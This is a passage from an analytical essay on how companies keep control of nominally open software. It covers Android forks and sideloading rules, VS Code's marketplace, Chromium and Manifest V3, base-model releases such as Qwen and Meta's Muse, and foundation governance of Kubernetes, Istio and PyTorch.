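Google's main justification for restricting forks was that Android would otherwise fragment into versions that cannot run each other's apps. This worry is reasonable, because a developer who has to test an app on five incompatible systems may support only the largest, and buyers of the other four may blame Android for the missing apps. Google also argued that bad forks would damage its reputation and that their makers would profit from technology Google had paid for.

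The General Court pointed out that nobody had objected to compatibility tests on phones with Google's apps. The Commission objected only to the ban on selling other devices without those apps. Google could have protected its reputation by reserving the Android name for devices that passed the tests. Other companies can profit from the code because Google decided to publish it.

On appeal, Google made a stronger argument. The General Court had cited Android's success as evidence that fragmentation did not threaten its survival, but Android had grown under the disputed rules and might have grown more slowly without them. Google said the court should have looked at open systems that did less to prevent fragmentation. The CJEU rejected this part of the appeal as inadmissible because it reviews only questions of law, so neither court decided how much harm fragmentation would have done. Reserving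 the Android name still looks like enough for a product like Amazon's, which was sold as a Fire tablet, so buyers had little reason to blame Android for any problems.

Google responded publicly to the fine by saying that "Android has created more choice for everyone, not less" (Fortune, 2018). That is probably true compared with a market in which every device maker wrote its own operating system. The Commission itself accepted in court that Android had increased opportunities for Google's competitors.

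### Private development and registered developers

Google has tightened its control of Android again since 2025. In March of that year it told the news site Android Authority that it would move all Android development in-house, out of public view. It already developed most of the system privately, but some parts, such as the Bluetooth software, were developed in public. Google said that keeping the public and private copies in sync took too much work. It still publishes the code of finished versions, but outsiders can no longer see changes as they are made.

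In January 2026 Google also cut source releases from four a year to two, in the second and fourth quarters, giving "platform stability" as the reason. An update that reaches Google's own phones in the third quarter may therefore reach an independent fork about three months later. According to Controlplane Labs, large partners such as Samsung see the code earlier. The licence, which has not changed, covers code that Google has published but does not oblige Google to publish the next version by any particular date.

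Google's newest restriction requires app developers to verify their identity, even if they distribute their apps outside the Play Store. The rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). They apply only to devices that have passed Google's certification tests, so forks without Google's approval are exempt. A global rollout begins in January 2027 (Simons, 2026, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*).

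Google's reason for requiring developers to register is security. *Android developer verification* cites an analysis by Google that found over 90 times more malware from sources outside the Play Store than on it. This shows a problem, but not how much of it registration will solve, since criminals can use false or borrowed identities. The campaign Keep Android Open objects that developers must pay Google a fee, show government identification and list all their apps. Phone owners can still allow unregistered apps by opening a menu for developers, confirming that nobody is pressuring them, restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours. The campaign therefore overstates the change when it claims that people lose the right to run the software they choose.

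By Google's count, developers have already registered the apps behind more than 99% of installations, so most people won't notice a change. More importantly, Google can now make it hard to install an app that never passed through its store.

### Visual Studio Code

Microsoft controls its code editor, Visual Studio Code, in a similar way. It has published most of the source code under the MIT licence since 2015, but the version people download under that name has a more restrictive licence. Extensions let the editor handle particular programming languages and tools, and the terms of Microsoft's extension marketplace allow extensions from it to be used only with Microsoft's products. Some of the best extensions, such as Microsoft's Pylance for Python, are closed.

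These terms affected Cursor, an AI code editor built on a fork of Visual Studio Code, in April 2025. Microsoft began to enforce a restriction already in the licence, and its extension for C and C++ stopped working in Cursor. Cursor turned to open replacements. Forks can also get extensions from Open VSX, as Amazon's Kiro does. The non-profit Eclipse Foundation runs this public registry.

The closed marketplace was a nuisance for Cursor but did not stop it, and in November 2025 investors valued its maker at $29.3 billion. Cursor did better than Fire OS partly because a programming extension is much easier to replace than an app store with millions of apps. Programmers can also try the fork while keeping their old editor on the same computer, whereas few people carry a second phone on which to try another operating system.

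### Closed layers around open-weight models

A model's weights produce only text, so an assistant needs other software to search the web, open files or test code. When the model writes a request for one of these tasks, this agent software carries it out, adds the results to the prompt and runs the model again. If a customer uses open agent software, moving to another host usually means changing an address and a password. But if the customer relies on a seller's own search tool, code-testing service and stored memory, those stay with the seller when the customer moves the weights. The customer is then in the same position as the taxi developer without Play Services.

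The company that adds such a layer may not be the one that made the model. In March 2026 Cursor acknowledged that it had built its coding model, Composer 2, by further training Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5. Cursor's customers got a closed model inside a closed editor, although both had started from open releases. Unlike Google with Android, Moonshot did not own the closed layer and had no equivalent of the Play Store with which to set conditions.

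The parallel with Android is weakest here. Mike Conover, who runs the research-software company Brightwave, said at a press conference in May 2026 that models all accept requests in much the same format and that "the switching costs are very, very low" (transcribed in apenwarr (2026), *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*). Brightwave swaps models according to the job. Switching is easier for a company that designed its product for it than for one with two years of work in a single seller's tools. Still, open agent programs exist, among them OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and customers do not yet expect to find any closed one everywhere.

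Legal cover can also make the same weights worth more from one seller than from another. IBM publishes its Granite models under the Apache licence, but its promise to cover copyright claims over their output applies when customers use them through its own platform, watsonx. A bank may well decide that it can't use the free copy without that cover. Another host or an insurer could offer similar cover, though, which limits IBM's advantage.

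Moonshot has an early counterpart to Android's compatibility tests. Companies that host an open-weight model sometimes compress it or set it up badly, which causes the model to make mistakes when it calls tools. In 2025 Moonshot published a test that compares other hosts' versions of Kimi K2 with its own. The test helps customers, and a host that does poorly loses only some reputation. Device makers had to pass Google's tests to get the Play Store, which gave Google power over them. Moonshot would gain similar power over hosts if large customers bought only from approved hosts and Moonshot attached conditions to its approval. A licence can restrict competitors more directly, as Qwen's clause on rival work assistants does.

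Android's history is most likely to repeat in device defaults, because Google still controls that route to users. Phone makers can license its closed Gemini assistant through the same agreement as the Play Store, and Samsung receives financial benefits for promoting it, according to the Competition and Markets Authority. An assistant built on an open-weight model may be just as intelligent, but most people will find it less useful than Gemini if it can't be activated by a spoken phrase, see what is on the screen or act inside other apps.

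Samsung may choose which phones to promote Gemini on, so a rival doesn't have to outbid Google for the whole range, as it would in the example with the €20 payment. Regulators have also acted much earlier this time. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute Gemini. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* records that on 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open Android to competing AI services. BTW Media reports that the order covers 11 functions, including voice activation, actions across apps and the use of models that run on the phone itself, and that most of the changes are due by August 2027. The Commission argues that Android phones, which about 60% of European mobile users have, are a key way for AI services to reach people.

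The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, claims that without the order these users would be locked into Gemini as their only operating-system-level assistant. The order removes technical obstacles but doesn't make anyone change a default, and the Windows phone figures suggest that many people won't.

### The case for an Android of AI

Some people in the industry think AI needs something like Android. Avery Pennarun, head of the networking company Tailscale, argued at the same press conference that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are each building an "iPhone of AI", a polished product in which one company supplies every part. He would like a cheaper, more flexible alternative alongside them, in which customers could combine models, agent software and connections from many suppliers. The parts might fit together less well, but a customer could replace any one of them. Tailscale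 sells software for connecting such parts, so it would gain from this arrangement.

Android supports part of Pennarun's case. It gave phone makers without their own operating system something to sell and gave buyers cheap phones. But Google paid for most of the work to help its search business, and the control that Pennarun wants to avoid came with the funding. He describes something closer to web server software, where many companies pay for shared parts and none can demand exclusivity, because the others would carry on without any company that tried.

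## Control of the next version: Chromium and base models

Many companies, including some of Google's competitors, work together in public on Chromium, the open code beneath Chrome. None has to sign anything like the Android contracts. Google still controls the next version because it writes most of the code.

### How writing the code becomes control

A browser's engine turns the code of a web page into something people can see and click, and the interface around it holds the address bar, tabs and settings. The engine accounts for most of a browser's code and most of its cost. The only major engines left are Google's Blink (part of Chromium), Apple's WebKit and Mozilla's Gecko. More than two dozen browsers use Chromium. *The Technical Feasibility of Divesting Google Chrome* (Rescorla and Cooper, 2025) puts Chromium at over 35 million lines of code.

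Anyone can propose a change to Chromium. *Open at the Core* (Haese and Peukert, 2025) explains that at least two reviewers must approve it, including a "code owner" responsible for that part of the program. A feature that changes how web pages behave also needs approval from three members of a small group called the API owners. Google's employees go through the same process as everyone else. But people become reviewers and owners by contributing a lot of good work, so the company that employs most of the contributors also employs most of the people who judge new proposals.

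Google has tried to make it easier for outsiders to contribute to Chromium. In 2020 it admitted the first outside developer to the project's leadership and began allowing features that Chrome itself did not use, according to CNET's *Google gets web allies by letting outsiders help build Chrome's foundation*. Three years later, *External Contributions*, a Google presentation (Shruthi, 2023), still listed slow code review and the path to code ownership as problems.

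Google made over 100,000 changes to Chromium in 2024, about 94% of the total, according to its blog post *Announcing Supporters of Chromium-based Browsers* (Sreekanta, 2025). Haese and Peukert's estimates for a typical day imply similar shares in earlier years.

| Period | Google's share of changes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to December 2018 | About 94% | Calculated from Haese and Peukert |
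| December 2018 to January 2020 | About 91% | Calculated from Haese and Peukert |
| January 2020 to December 2021 | About 92% | Calculated from Haese and Peukert |
| 2024 | About 94% | Sreekanta |

These percentages may be slightly too high because Haese and Peukert, like Chromium's own counting scripts, count every chromium.org address as Google's, which the project acknowledges is sometimes wrong. A count of changes also gives a one-line fix the same weight as a new feature.

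Microsoft is now the largest contributor to Chromium outside Google. Its share of the changes from outside Google was 16% in the first part of 2023 (Kardell, 2023, in *Igalia*) and 46% in 2025 (Igalia, *Doing Our Share for the Web in 2025*, 2026). If Google still made about 94% of all changes in 2025, Microsoft made less than 3%. Brave and Vivaldi, two smaller browsers that depend on Chromium, were not among the ten largest outside contributors.

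### The cost of a changed copy

A company can change anything in its own copy of Chromium without asking Google. But Google keeps changing the same code, so the company has to combine each new version with its own changes. Where both have changed the same lines, a programmer must work out what the combined code should do. Skipping versions is dangerous because new versions fix security holes, and attackers can learn from the published fixes where the holes were.

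Google's 100,000 changes in 2024 came to about 7,700 for each four-week version. Suppose that 0.2% of them collide with a rival's alterations and that each collision takes half a day to resolve. The rival's work per version is then

n × p × t = 7,700 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 7.7 days

where n is the number of changes by Google, p is the share that collide and t is the time each collision takes. If the rival alters ten times as much of the code and p rises to 2%, the work rises to 77 days, or about four programmers who do nothing else. These collision rates are invented, but they show why the cost depends on how far a copy departs from Google's. Rescorla and Cooper find that most Chromium browsers stick to adding features to the interface, switching features off, and replacing Google's online services with others.

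A company could also stop taking Google's changes and maintain the engine itself. Sreekanta puts Google's maintenance costs at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, not counting new features. Rescorla, a former chief technology officer of Firefox, and Cooper think an independent owner could manage with less, since Apple and Mozilla maintain competitive engines with far fewer resources than Google. But Mozilla depends on Google's money, because most of its income comes from Google's payments to be the default search engine in Firefox.

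### Manifest V3

The most contested decision in Chromium's history was Google's change to the rules for browser extensions, small programs that people add to their browsers. Under the old rules, Manifest V2, an ad blocker could examine each request a page made and use its own code to decide whether to stop it. In late 2018, Google began to set out a replacement, Manifest V3, under which an ad blocker gives the browser a list of things to block and the browser does the blocking.

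Google said this would make browsing faster and safer, because an extension that controls every request can do a lot of harm. Critics answered that extensions could still read the requests, so the gain in privacy was small, while ad blockers lost the ability to make more complicated decisions. They also pointed out that Google earns most of its money from advertising. After complaints, Google raised the limit on blocking rules from 30,000 to more than 300,000, but it did not bring back the old method. Chrome began switching off Manifest V2 extensions for ordinary users in October 2024 and ended the last exemption, for companies, in mid-2025. The full version of uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker, stopped working in Chrome.

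Both motives may have played a part, but it matters more for control that other companies objected for six years without changing the main decision.

Brave lost the least because its ad blocker is built into the browser and does not depend on the extension rules. It also promised to supply four Manifest V2 extensions, including uBlock Origin, from its own servers and to keep them working for as long as it could. Vivaldi has a built-in blocker too, but it said in 2024 that it would support Manifest V2 only while the code remained in Chromium. Microsoft had announced in 2020 that Edge would adopt the new rules. Firefox, which has its own engine, accepted Manifest V3 extensions and kept the old blocking method.

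The Chromium browsers could therefore keep blocking ads, but it was hard for them to keep letting any outside programmer write a blocker as powerful as the old ones. Once Google deletes a feature from Chromium, a rival that wants to keep it has to adapt the old code to each new version.

Refusing a new feature is much easier. In 2021 Google began testing FLoC, which sorted people into groups by their browsing history so that advertisers could target them. Brave and Vivaldi switched it off in their own browsers, and Google dropped it the next year.

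### Standards and the search case

Google's influence reaches browsers that contain none of its code. Web developers mostly test pages in the browser most of their visitors use, and Chrome has about four billion users. If Google adds a feature and popular sites adopt it, people with other browsers see broken pages and may blame the browser. Microsoft had this problem with its own engine, EdgeHTML. Haese and Peukert list compatibility trouble among the likely reasons the first version of Edge failed.

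Google's control has limits. The group that maintains the HTML standard normally adds a feature only if at least two engine makers support it. Apple also requires every iPhone browser outside the European Union and Japan to use WebKit, so few developers can ignore that engine. Google added features that let web pages connect to USB and Bluetooth devices, but Apple and Mozilla refused to adopt them because of the privacy and security risks, and they have not become general standards. However, Microsoft's decision to give up its own engine left one fewer company able to refuse such features.

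In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and the US Justice Department asked him to order the sale of Chrome. Rescorla and Cooper judged a sale technically feasible, as long as Google also gave up its sole control over Chromium updates. Open Web Advocacy, a campaign group, objected that Google funded an estimated 90% of Chromium's development and that the makers of smaller browsers could not replace the money.

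In September 2025 Mehta rejected the sale of Chrome and instead restricted Google's conduct, including by banning exclusive contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). NTD's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors* reports that he wrote that the government had "overreached", because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints. Both sides appealed in early 2026. The remedies dealt with how Google distributes its products and did not change its control over Chromium's code.

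Chromium clearly meets two of the tests for capture, since many browsers depend on it and cannot easily avoid Google's decisions. Whether Google uses this position to its own advantage is more debatable, because Manifest V3 also had a security purpose. Google's self-interest is clearest in Chrome itself. Google Lens, a tool for searching with images, works in Chrome only if Google is the default search engine, according to the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025).

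### What changed when Microsoft joined

Microsoft announced in December 2018 that it would rebuild Edge on Chromium, and released the new browser in January 2020. Haese and Peukert used this switch to study what happens to an open project when a large company joins. They compared Chromium with WebKit and Gecko, from 2016 to 2021, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in Chromium) − (change in the other projects)

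Subtracting the change in the other projects is meant to remove trends that affect all browsers. This works only if Chromium would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others.

Between the announcement and the release, daily changes to Chromium rose by 19% relative to WebKit and Gecko. This was mostly because changes to those two projects fell by about 13%, while changes to Chromium rose by only about 3%. After the release, the difference was no longer statistically significant. With only three projects, even the significant results are shaky. A further comparison with Linux pointed to an increase in two of the three versions of the calculation.

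Before the announcement, Google made an estimated 132 changes on a typical day, and contributors outside Google and Microsoft made about 8. The outsiders' daily total rose to about 11 while Microsoft was preparing the new Edge, then fell to about 9. By then Google was making about 139 changes a day and Microsoft about 3. Haese and Peukert report that outside contributions increased by 6% after Microsoft joined, but Google's rose by 5%, so outside contributions barely grew relative to Google's.

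The effects on security were larger. The number of people reporting security holes in Edge rose by 271% compared with the control browsers, Firefox and Safari, probably in part because Microsoft had begun paying for such reports. Google also fixed more holes in Chrome, so Chrome users benefited too.

Edge became more capable but less distinctive. The average time between its releases fell from 203 days to 53. It gained 122 features that Chrome already had, while Microsoft dropped 16 of the 17 that only Edge had offered. Pages took more than a second longer to load in Haese and Peukert's tests. Edge's market share rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to browsers not based on Chromium, but the combined share of Edge and Internet Explorer, Microsoft's older browser, did not rise significantly. Edge's gains came from Internet Explorer and smaller browsers, not from Chrome.

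Haese and Peukert then looked for the same pattern in 13,740 open source AI projects on GitHub. They compared activity before and after the first contribution by a company that had not been involved at the start. In projects that began with a company's involvement, monthly contributions from others roughly doubled, while in community projects they rose by about three-quarters. The owners of both kinds of project also contributed roughly a third more.

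These results count against the fear that companies drive volunteers away. They are weaker evidence that a company's arrival causes the growth, because companies may join projects that are already becoming popular. The data cover programs for building and running AI, not model weights.

More contributions do not necessarily mean shared control. Microsoft's contributions grew while Google carried out Manifest V3. In a ProMarket article, Haese and Peukert themselves warn that open code does not guarantee a community real influence over a project, and they urge policymakers to ask who decides which features to adopt or delay.

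Shared funding has the same limit. In January 2025, while the court was considering a sale of Chrome, Google helped launch a fund for Chromium work with Meta, Microsoft and Opera. The Linux Foundation's *Supporters of Chromium-Based Browsers* specifies that Chromium stays under its existing governance. The fund can pay for more work, but the same people still approve changes. Members could eventually gain more say if they used the fund to train outside code owners.

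### Building on somebody else's model

A base model is a general model that other people train further for their own purposes. Its maker controls the next version more completely than Google controls the next version of Chromium. Microsoft can write a piece of Chromium and ask reviewers to accept it, but nobody outside Alibaba can submit a change to the next Qwen. A training run adjusts all the weights together, so outsiders have no separate pieces to write and submit for review. They can publish useful data and techniques, but the maker decides whether to use them.

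Many people are in this position. Constellation Research quotes a 2026 report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that counts derivative models by source. The report gives Meta's numbers only as ratios, so the table's figures for Meta are calculated from those ratios.

| Source | Derivative models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen | 151,448 |
| Google, including Gemma | 82,506 |
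| Meta, all models | About 58,000 |
| Meta's Llama alone | About 32,000 |

In the first seven months of 2026, people added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. But many derivatives are only compressed copies or abandoned experiments. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, for example, is a repackaged copy of a Meta model, published the day Meta released the original. The counts reflect which models people build on, not how many businesses would suffer if a maker stopped releasing models, and downloads may be concentrated in far fewer models.

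The owner of a derivative model can keep running it indefinitely, teach it new tasks, add recent facts through further training, or compress it for cheaper hardware. If the licence is permissive, a maker that stops releasing weights can't take any of this away. Unlike a browser, old weights also don't need constant security fixes. A model that sorted insurance claims well last year will sort the same kind of claims as well this year.

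Further training is much less effective at keeping an old model competitive with new ones. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares the company's newest model with the older Muse Spark 1.3. When the two did equally well on the kinds of tasks Meta had trained them for, the newer one did better on unfamiliar tasks. Meta's explanation is that further training carries over better to new tasks when the base model is larger and stronger. Meta is describing its own product, but its account fits the common experience that a small tuned model is good at the job it was tuned for and disappointing at others.

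Nor can the owner of a derivative simply merge in the maker's next version. Suppose the original weights are w1 and further training changes them by Δ:

derivative = w1 + Δ

If the maker trains a new model, w2, from scratch, then w2 + Δ will normally be useless. Training starts from random values, so numbers at the same position in the two files can have completely different functions. The files may also differ in size. The owner has to repeat the training, starting from w2. Adding Δ sometimes works if w2 is a further-trained version of w1, as Kimi K3.1 Pro is of Kimi K3. Mainly the owner's data and tests carry over from one generation to the next.

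### Meta's path from Llama to Muse

Developers who had built on Llama learned in 2026 that they had little say in what Meta released next. Meta had published the weights of its main language models since Llama 2 in 2023. After a disappointing reception for Llama 4 in April 2025, it reorganized its AI work and spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI. A year later it released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. Fortune (2026) reported that only selected partners could connect their software to the model, which made it even less open than the paid models of Meta's rivals. *Life After Llama* describes the worry this caused among developers with Llama-based projects.

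| Release | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 3 and 4 | July 2023 to April 2025 | Downloadable |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Downloadable |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2, as Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Downloadable |

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. In an essay published with the release, Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed an answer to Chinese open models (Fortune, 2026).

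Meta kept the promise two months later by releasing Muse Spark Open, which is version 1.2 according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion weights and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. PyTorch describes tools that outsiders can use to train it further.

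Three days earlier, Meta had started selling access to Muse Wonder, which it called its most capable model. Muse Wonder's weights were evidently not public, since Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model. Meta's return to openness therefore did not extend to its best model, as one would expect from a company that wants developers to use its models but now also earns money from selling access.

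Some developers sympathized with Meta's earlier closed releases. The engineer Addy Osmani welcomed the low price of Muse Spark 1.1 and said he understood why Meta closed it, but hoped the company would reconsider. But low prices are little help to a company that needs to run the model on its own machines. For sixteen months after Llama 4, such a company had no new general-purpose model from Meta to download. Meta says it rebuilt its AI systems from first principles in this period, so work on Llama's weights would not carry over to Muse.

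Other companies also withhold the weights of their strongest models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, but it sells its main GPT models only as a service, and Anthropic sells Claude the same way, as Lambert points out. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not its Gemini models. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 while it was already selling Grok 4. Alibaba matters most here because so many people build on its models. It sold Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, the most capable Qwen models of early and late 2025, only as services, and released smaller models that anyone could download.

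### Changing models and changing engines

The best counterargument is that a company can change its base model much more easily than its browser engine. Microsoft took thirteen months to release its Chromium-based Edge after announcing it, even with its resources and a finished engine to adopt. A company that has kept its training data and tests may be able to retrain another model in days or weeks.

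There is a further reason why makers of base models have less hold over their customers. A browser company that stays with Chromium pays a modest cost for each new version, but would have to spend a great deal to leave. A company that tunes models usually has to repeat its work for each new generation, even if it stays with the same maker:

cost of staying = R + V

cost of leaving = R + V + E

R is the cost of retraining, V is the cost of testing, and E is the extra cost of getting to know an unfamiliar model, such as rewriting prompts and finding its typical mistakes. If R is $20,000, V is $100,000 and E is $30,000, switching models costs $150,000. But staying also requires retraining and testing, so leaving costs only $30,000 more, and the maker can't demand much before the customer goes elsewhere.

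The derivative counts suggest that people do switch base models. Llama was the base for 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups in 2023, yet Qwen now has almost five times as many derivatives as Llama. Some of the people building on Qwen may never have used Llama, so the counts don't measure how many switched or how difficult or expensive switching was, but they do show that Meta's early lead gave it no lasting control over which open models people build on.

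E will be much higher for some companies. A hospital may need a new safety review for every model it uses, and a company working in a less common language may find only one model family that handles it well. Makers could also make staying cheaper by releasing a series of closely related models, so that old tuning carries over. That would help customers in the short run but give them a stronger reason not to leave.

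Easy switching protects customers against one maker's decision only while another maker publishes a suitable model. In 2025 and early 2026, people who had relied on Llama could move to Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi. If the leading makers all kept their strongest models closed, they could still switch easily, but only among older or weaker models.

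## Foundations and shared governance: Kubernetes, PyTorch and agent protocols

Google owns Chromium and writes most of it. Some other sponsors have handed their projects to a software foundation, a non-profit that holds a project for everyone who works on it. This is the usual remedy when people worry about one company's control, and it has gone further with Kubernetes than with PyTorch.

### What a foundation owns

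A foundation typically owns a project's trademark, web addresses and accounts on code-sharing sites. The trademark matters because open source licences don't cover it. Suchter (2020) explains in a Google announcement, *Open and neutral*, that the Apache licence doesn't let people use a project's name in a way that would confuse customers. A sponsor that keeps the trademark can therefore decide which rivals may sell the software under the name customers know.

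Foundations also have budgets, which come mostly from members and events. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which holds Kubernetes, has charged its top members $370,000 a year, which includes a seat on its governing board. The money pays for conferences, marketing and test machines, but for very little programming. Most of the engineers work for companies, which can reassign them at any time. A foundation therefore can't make a project's former sponsor keep working on it, although it can stop the sponsor from shutting others out.

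### How Kubernetes is run

Google and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open projects, set up CNCF in 2015. Kubernetes formally became its first project in March 2016. Google still ran the machines that build and test the software, but in 2018 it began to hand these over too, along with $9 million in credits for its cloud.

A seven-person steering committee oversees Kubernetes. Anyone with 50 contributions to the project in the past year can normally vote, and the election rules limit each company to a third of the seats, or two of the seven. If a merger or a change of job takes a company over the limit, enough of its members must resign to bring it back within the limit. Employers may not campaign for their staff. After the 2025 election, Google had two seats, while Microsoft, Red Hat, DaoCloud, Minimus and Defense Unicorns had one each, according to Kubernetes' *Announcing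 the 2025 Steering Committee Election Results* (2025). Most decisions need four votes, so Google needed the support of at least two members from other companies. Both of its seats were up for election in 2026.

The limit has less effect than it seems to, because the committee doesn't make the technical decisions. Its charter directs it to delegate all of them to special interest groups, each responsible for part of the software. As in Chromium, a company gains influence in these groups by paying people to do good work for years.

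Google and Red Hat accounted for 83% of contributions before Kubernetes joined the foundation. Their share was down to 35% in 2019, according to CNCF (2019), but CNCF's *Project Journey Report* (2023) puts it at 46%. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, since the earlier one refers to code and the later one also counts reviews, comments and bug reports. The number of contributing companies had risen from 731 to 8,012, but most of them evidently contribute very little, since Google and Red Hat still made nearly half the contributions seven years after the handover.

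CNCF also runs a conformance test. A company that sells a version of Kubernetes runs a public set of checks on it and submits the results. If the product passes, the company may call it Certified Kubernetes. By 2023 more than 100 companies had taken part. The test deals with the same problem as Google's anti-fragmentation agreement for Android, but a company that fails loses only the right to use the name on that product, and it can sell other incompatible products without endangering its certified ones.

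Google gave up much of its control over Kubernetes, and other cloud providers soon benefited. In a 2018 survey reported in eWeek's *Kubernetes Development Infrastructure Moving Out of Google Control*, 63% of organisations ran Kubernetes on Amazon's cloud and 35% on Google's. Kubernetes therefore does not meet the second test of capture in terms of control of the code, leaving aside the income from hosting it.

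### Istio and the missing trademark

Google was slower to give up Istio, which manages the traffic between the many small programs that make up a large online service. IBM, a co-founder of the project, said the founders had agreed to give it to CNCF once it was mature. In October 2019 Google announced that it would keep Istio. The following July it transferred the trademark to the Open Usage Commons, a new organisation created by Google and chaired by Google's director of open source.

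Hall (2020), in *Istio Community Wary of Google's New Open Source Trademark Protection Scheme*, reports that IBM called the move disappointing and asked for a neutral body to manage both the project and its name. Google replied that people could already use the name without permission and that it had no interest in charging for it. That may well have been true, but a company building a business on Istio had to rely on Google's goodwill. The new organisation dealt only with trademarks, as Suchter acknowledged, and did not decide who got a vote.

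In April 2022 Google gave in, and Istio's leaders applied for the project to join CNCF, which accepted it that September. The trademark was to go to the Linux Foundation.

Nine of the thirteen seats on Istio's steering committee go to companies in proportion to their recent contributions. The project's members fill the other four by electing people whose employers hold none of those nine.

| Company | Contribution seats, 2025 | Contribution seats, 2026 |
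|---|---|---|
| Solo.io | 5 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 3 |
| Tetrate | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 0 |
| Huawei | 1 | 0 |
| Red Hat | 0 | 1 |

Google, which fought to keep the name, now has no seat, according to the list published by Istio (2026). Solo.io, which sells products based on Istio, has the most seats. Two of its representatives, John Howard and Louis Ryan, were still at Google in 2022 and evidently took their influence with them. In 2025, Solo.io held five seats, or 38% of the committee, which is more than Kubernetes' rules would allow. Neutral ownership of a trademark doesn't prevent a new company from becoming dominant, although Solo.io could lose its seats the same way Google did.

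### What changed when Meta gave up PyTorch

PyTorch is the software framework that most AI researchers use to build and train models. Meta released it in 2017 and surprised outsiders in September 2022 by handing it to a new PyTorch Foundation under the Linux Foundation. The code was already open, so the handover changed who controlled the project but not who could access the code. Yue and Nagle used the handover to study whether outside companies contribute more when a sponsor gives up control.

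They tracked whether each of 4,138 contributors changed the code in each month from April 2020 to September 2023. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because Meta was already talking privately to some companies. The table shows the average share of each group that was active in a given month, calculated from their regression results.

| Employer | Before | Transition | After |
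|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| App developers and cloud companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Yue and Nagle report a 25.7% rise in participation by outside companies, but they divide the increase by the later level. The rise is about 35% when measured from the starting level, as most readers would expect. The whole increase came from chip makers, whose participation roughly doubled. Yue and Nagle count Google as a chip maker because nearly all its work on PyTorch supported its own AI chips. Meta's participation dropped sharply after the announcement, but only from an unusually high level during the transition.

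The obvious objection is that ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made everybody more interested in AI. Yue and Nagle therefore compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, Google's rival framework, which kept its old governance. TensorFlow's contributors were already drifting away, so it was a poor direct control. But the gap between chip makers and other companies had moved in a similar way in both projects before the handover, which allowed a triple difference:

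effect = (chip makers − others, PyTorch) − (chip makers − others, TensorFlow)

Each term in brackets is the change in chip makers' participation minus the change in other outside companies' participation. In PyTorch, chip makers' participation rose by 9.7 percentage points and the other companies' fell by 1.9, a difference of 11.6. In TensorFlow, chip makers' participation fell by 3.5 points and the other companies' by 5.3, a difference of 1.8. The effect is therefore a statistically significant 9.8 points.

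Yue and Nagle's explanation is hold-up, the risk that Meta could drop support for a chip after its maker had made it work with PyTorch. Companies that build apps are less exposed because they use only the ordinary commands everyone uses, which Meta is unlikely to break. Chip makers therefore had more to gain from a board that could object. People at the Linux Foundation told Yue and Nagle that companies brought questions about chip support to the board.

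The account is plausible, and the split between chip makers and other companies is hard to explain without something like it. But PyTorch had only one handover, which affected all its contributors at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. The increase for outside companies as a whole is not statistically significant after the transition. TensorFlow was also losing ground, which gave chip makers a separate reason to work on PyTorch. Yue and Nagle answer that very few individuals moved from one project to the other, but a company can shift its budget by hiring different people. PyTorch 2.0, announced in December 2022, also made new chips easier to support, though it can't explain a rise that began that spring.

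The rise in contributions came from chip makers that were not on the first board, while those that were, such as Nvidia and AMD, contributed less as a group. Yue and Nagle suggest that Nvidia already had little to fear, because PyTorch could hardly drop support for the most popular AI chips.

Meta also gave up less control than the announcement implied. The board handles business matters, and the technical leaders stayed the same. As late as July 2024, only Meta employees could merge changes into the main code, because Meta runs its own systems on the newest version. Chip makers may have responded to what they expected the foundation to become.

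Meta wrote over 70% of the changes in the period studied, so its decisions still matter most. Other companies wrote about 18% over the project's history to 2024. If they wrote a third more, the total number of changes would grow by about 6%, but Meta could cancel that gain by cutting its own work by less than 9%. Yue and Nagle found that total participation barely rose. They warn against promoting shared governance regardless of the consequences, because a sponsor with less control has less reason to invest. Their warning is more credible because Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation.

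### vLLM and the Model Context Protocol

The PyTorch Foundation has since taken in other projects. The most important for open-weight models is vLLM, a program that serves many users' requests efficiently on one set of chips. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined the foundation in 2025. A hosting company that relies on vLLM doesn't have to worry that a rival owns it.

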